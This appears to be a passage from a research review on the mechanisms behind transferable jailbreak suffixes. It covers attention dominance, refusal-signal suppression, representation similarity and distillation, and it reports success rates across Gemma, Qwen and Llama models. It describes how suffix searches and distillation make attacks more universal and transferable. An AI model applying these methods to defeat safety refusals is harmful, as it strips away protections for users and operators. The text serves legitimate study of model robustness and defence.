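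Both interventions concerned transfer between requests on one model. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence about transfer between models. They added the aim of weakening the source model's refusal activity, which made the best GCG suffix much more successful on GPT-4o. Reducing the refusal signal in one model can therefore make a suffix more successful on another, at least when that suffix is the best of a large batch.

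### Suffixes that dominate attention

The push describes a suffix's effect on the model's activations but not how the suffix produces that effect. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif looked for the cause in attention, the part of the model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They worked mostly with Gemma2-2B and ran some checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

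The model predicts its first word from the activations at the end of the marker that opens its turn. In an experiment on 1,000 successful attacks, blocking attention from the suffix to this marker made nearly all of them fail. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally.

The suffix does more than make the model begin with "Sure". When the researchers supplied an affirmative opening themselves, blocking the same route still stopped most attacks. In the reverse experiment, they took the attention outputs at the marker from a successful attack and put them into a failed attack on the same request. The failed attack then usually succeeded.

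To measure how much the suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let Y be everything that attention adds to the activation of the marker's last token in one layer, and Yₛ the part that comes from the suffix. Then

dominance = (Yₛ · Y) / ‖Y‖².

For example, if Y is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), its dominance score is 12/16, or 0.75. All the tokens' scores add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other appended text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. In some layers, GCG suffixes accounted for nearly all of the total, while the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

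This fits well with the results on the refusal direction. If little information about the request reaches the marker, the activation there should differ less between harmful and harmless requests. The model can still answer the request, presumably because the tokens it writes next can attend to the request again.

The study then compared each suffix's dominance with its universality across requests, measured as its success rate on 741 harmful requests. Each suffix came from a search on a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. For 350 suffixes on Gemma2, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). For 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5, it was 0.62 (0.46 to 0.74).

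These correlations are moderate, so two suffixes with the same dominance can still differ a good deal in universality. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the roughly 1,200 Gemma2 suffixes, which include some from intermediate stages, came from only 300 searches, and suffixes from the same search are likely to resemble each other.

Interventions on attention had larger effects than interventions on the push. When the researchers weakened the strongest attention links from the user's text to the marker, the success rate on a test set of GCG attacks fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two points or less. Searches that favoured attention to the suffix raised average universality from 11% to 21% on Gemma2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5.

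These findings concern universality across requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues found similar patterns on different models, but they used separate suffixes for each model and did not test whether a suffix that dominates attention in Gemma2 also does so in Llama 3.1. Their results are good evidence that the same kind of mechanism operates in several models, but a suffix that triggers it in one model may not trigger it in another.

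### The geometric account of 2023

Subhash and colleagues offered an earlier explanation, based on triggers for GPT-2. They suggested that a nonsensical trigger acts like a point in the same region of the model's internal space as the text it was made to produce. The model would, in effect, treat the gibberish as a meaningful passage on the same subject and continue it.

To test this, they took GPT-2's final-layer representations of ten groups of sentences, reduced them to fewer dimensions and measured the distances between groups. A trigger made to produce racist text lay closer to racist sentences than to sentences on other subjects. They found similar results for two other triggers, one about a flat Earth and one against vaccination, but these also lay close to sentences that took the opposite view. GPT-2 sometimes continued these two triggers with text that took the opposite view.

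The evidence is thin. Subhash and colleagues used only three triggers, and because each contained words related to its subject, vocabulary alone could have placed it near the matching sentences. They cautioned that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture. They also found no conclusive sign that the model gave triggers a disproportionate share of its attention. That doesn't contradict the later finding on Gemma2, because they studied different models and did not isolate the flow to the marker before the reply.

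The account doesn't apply directly to chatbots. A trigger for GPT-2 only had to steer the model towards a subject, whereas a jailbreak suffix has to steer it away from refusal, since the request already supplies the subject. Subhash and colleagues observed transfer among several models that use the same tokenizer, but they called the reason an open problem. If their account is right, a trigger should transfer when two models place the same text in corresponding regions. Testing this requires a way to compare the regions.

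### Similarity between models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, made such a comparison for 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They took 10,000 harmless instructions and found, for each instruction, the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. Two models count as similar if they often agree on these neighbours. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbour pairs in the two models,

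similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|.

If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours of an average instruction, their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Values above 0.5 were rare.

They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, using 33 strategies on 313 harmful requests. Most of the prompts used other kinds of jailbreak, such as role play or encoded text, rather than optimised suffixes. For each pair of models, they calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). The measure is the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target had scored higher on the source than one that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 means the source scores predict success no better than chance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

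No pair of very similar models had a low score. Scores varied widely among less similar pairs, and some were high. Similarity and score were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs. Three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

A target that refuses 99% of attacks can still score close to 1 if the few successes are the jailbreaks that were strongest on the source, so the score isn't a success rate. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions for each pair, because their similarity measure is the same in both directions. Their chart therefore can't show asymmetries like the one between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Models from one family also tend to share training data and safety methods, either of which could produce both similar representations and similar weaknesses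 without one causing the other.

The researchers addressed this last problem with an experiment close to the one proposed in 2023. They trained three open student models only on answers that teachers from other families gave to harmless instructions. Similarity rose in all three cases. For a Qwen student of Gemma-2 27B, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours in every 100.

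Transfer to the teachers improved in all three cases, but the two tests measured different things. One used the fixed collection of jailbreaks and averaged the teacher's scores over those that were strong on the student. Distillation made the student a better guide to which prompts would work on the teacher, but it can't have made any prompt more effective, because neither the prompts nor the teacher had changed. In the other test, the researchers optimised new GCG suffixes on each student before and after distillation, and the later suffixes transferred better. This is the most direct evidence so far that distillation helps suffixes transfer.

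Distillation may improve transfer for reasons other than greater similarity, since it also changes a student's style and how it begins its answers. During training, similarity rose sharply and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

DistilLlama2-7B is also a problem for this account. It starts from the same base model as its teacher and is trained to copy the teacher's answers, so the two should represent text in much the same way, although nobody seems to have measured this. If they do, the failure of suffixes to transfer between them suggests that similar representations are not enough when the teacher is robust.

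### Predicting transfer to an untested family

A useful theory would predict how well a suffix will work on a model from a new family before anyone tries it. None of these studies tested such a prediction. Ball and colleagues fitted their regressions to the same results the regressions describe. For transfer between models, they had only one pair of models, and the effects were significant in only one direction.

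The push is also of little use for predicting whether a suffix will transfer, because calculating it requires running the target model with the suffix and reading its activations. Someone who can do that can usually let the model write its answer as well. Outsiders can't calculate the push for a closed model. The dominance score has the same limitations. Either measure might still help a developer screen many suffixes quickly, since neither requires the model to generate an answer.

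The distillation hypothesis can help forecast whether a suffix will transfer without access to the target, if one knows which model's answers the source model learned from. It correctly predicts that GPT-3.5 would be an easy target for Vicuna suffixes, but it would have been wrong about Llama2-7B-Chat and its student.

A suffix also doesn't transfer reliably between models in the same family. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a small test of a suffix that was made on Gemma-2-2B and that another model had partly rewritten as readable text. The suffix worked on 7 of 22 new requests to Gemma-2-2B, but on only one of the same 22 for each of two other Gemma models.

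Similarity between models' representations is the most promising basis for predicting transfer because researchers can measure it with harmless text before they try any attack. They could test it using the ordinary success rates of GCG suffixes, by fitting the relationship between similarity and transfer on two model families and predicting the results for a third. But a model from a new family will often have low similarity to the available source models, and Angell and colleagues found both strong and weak transfer at low similarity.
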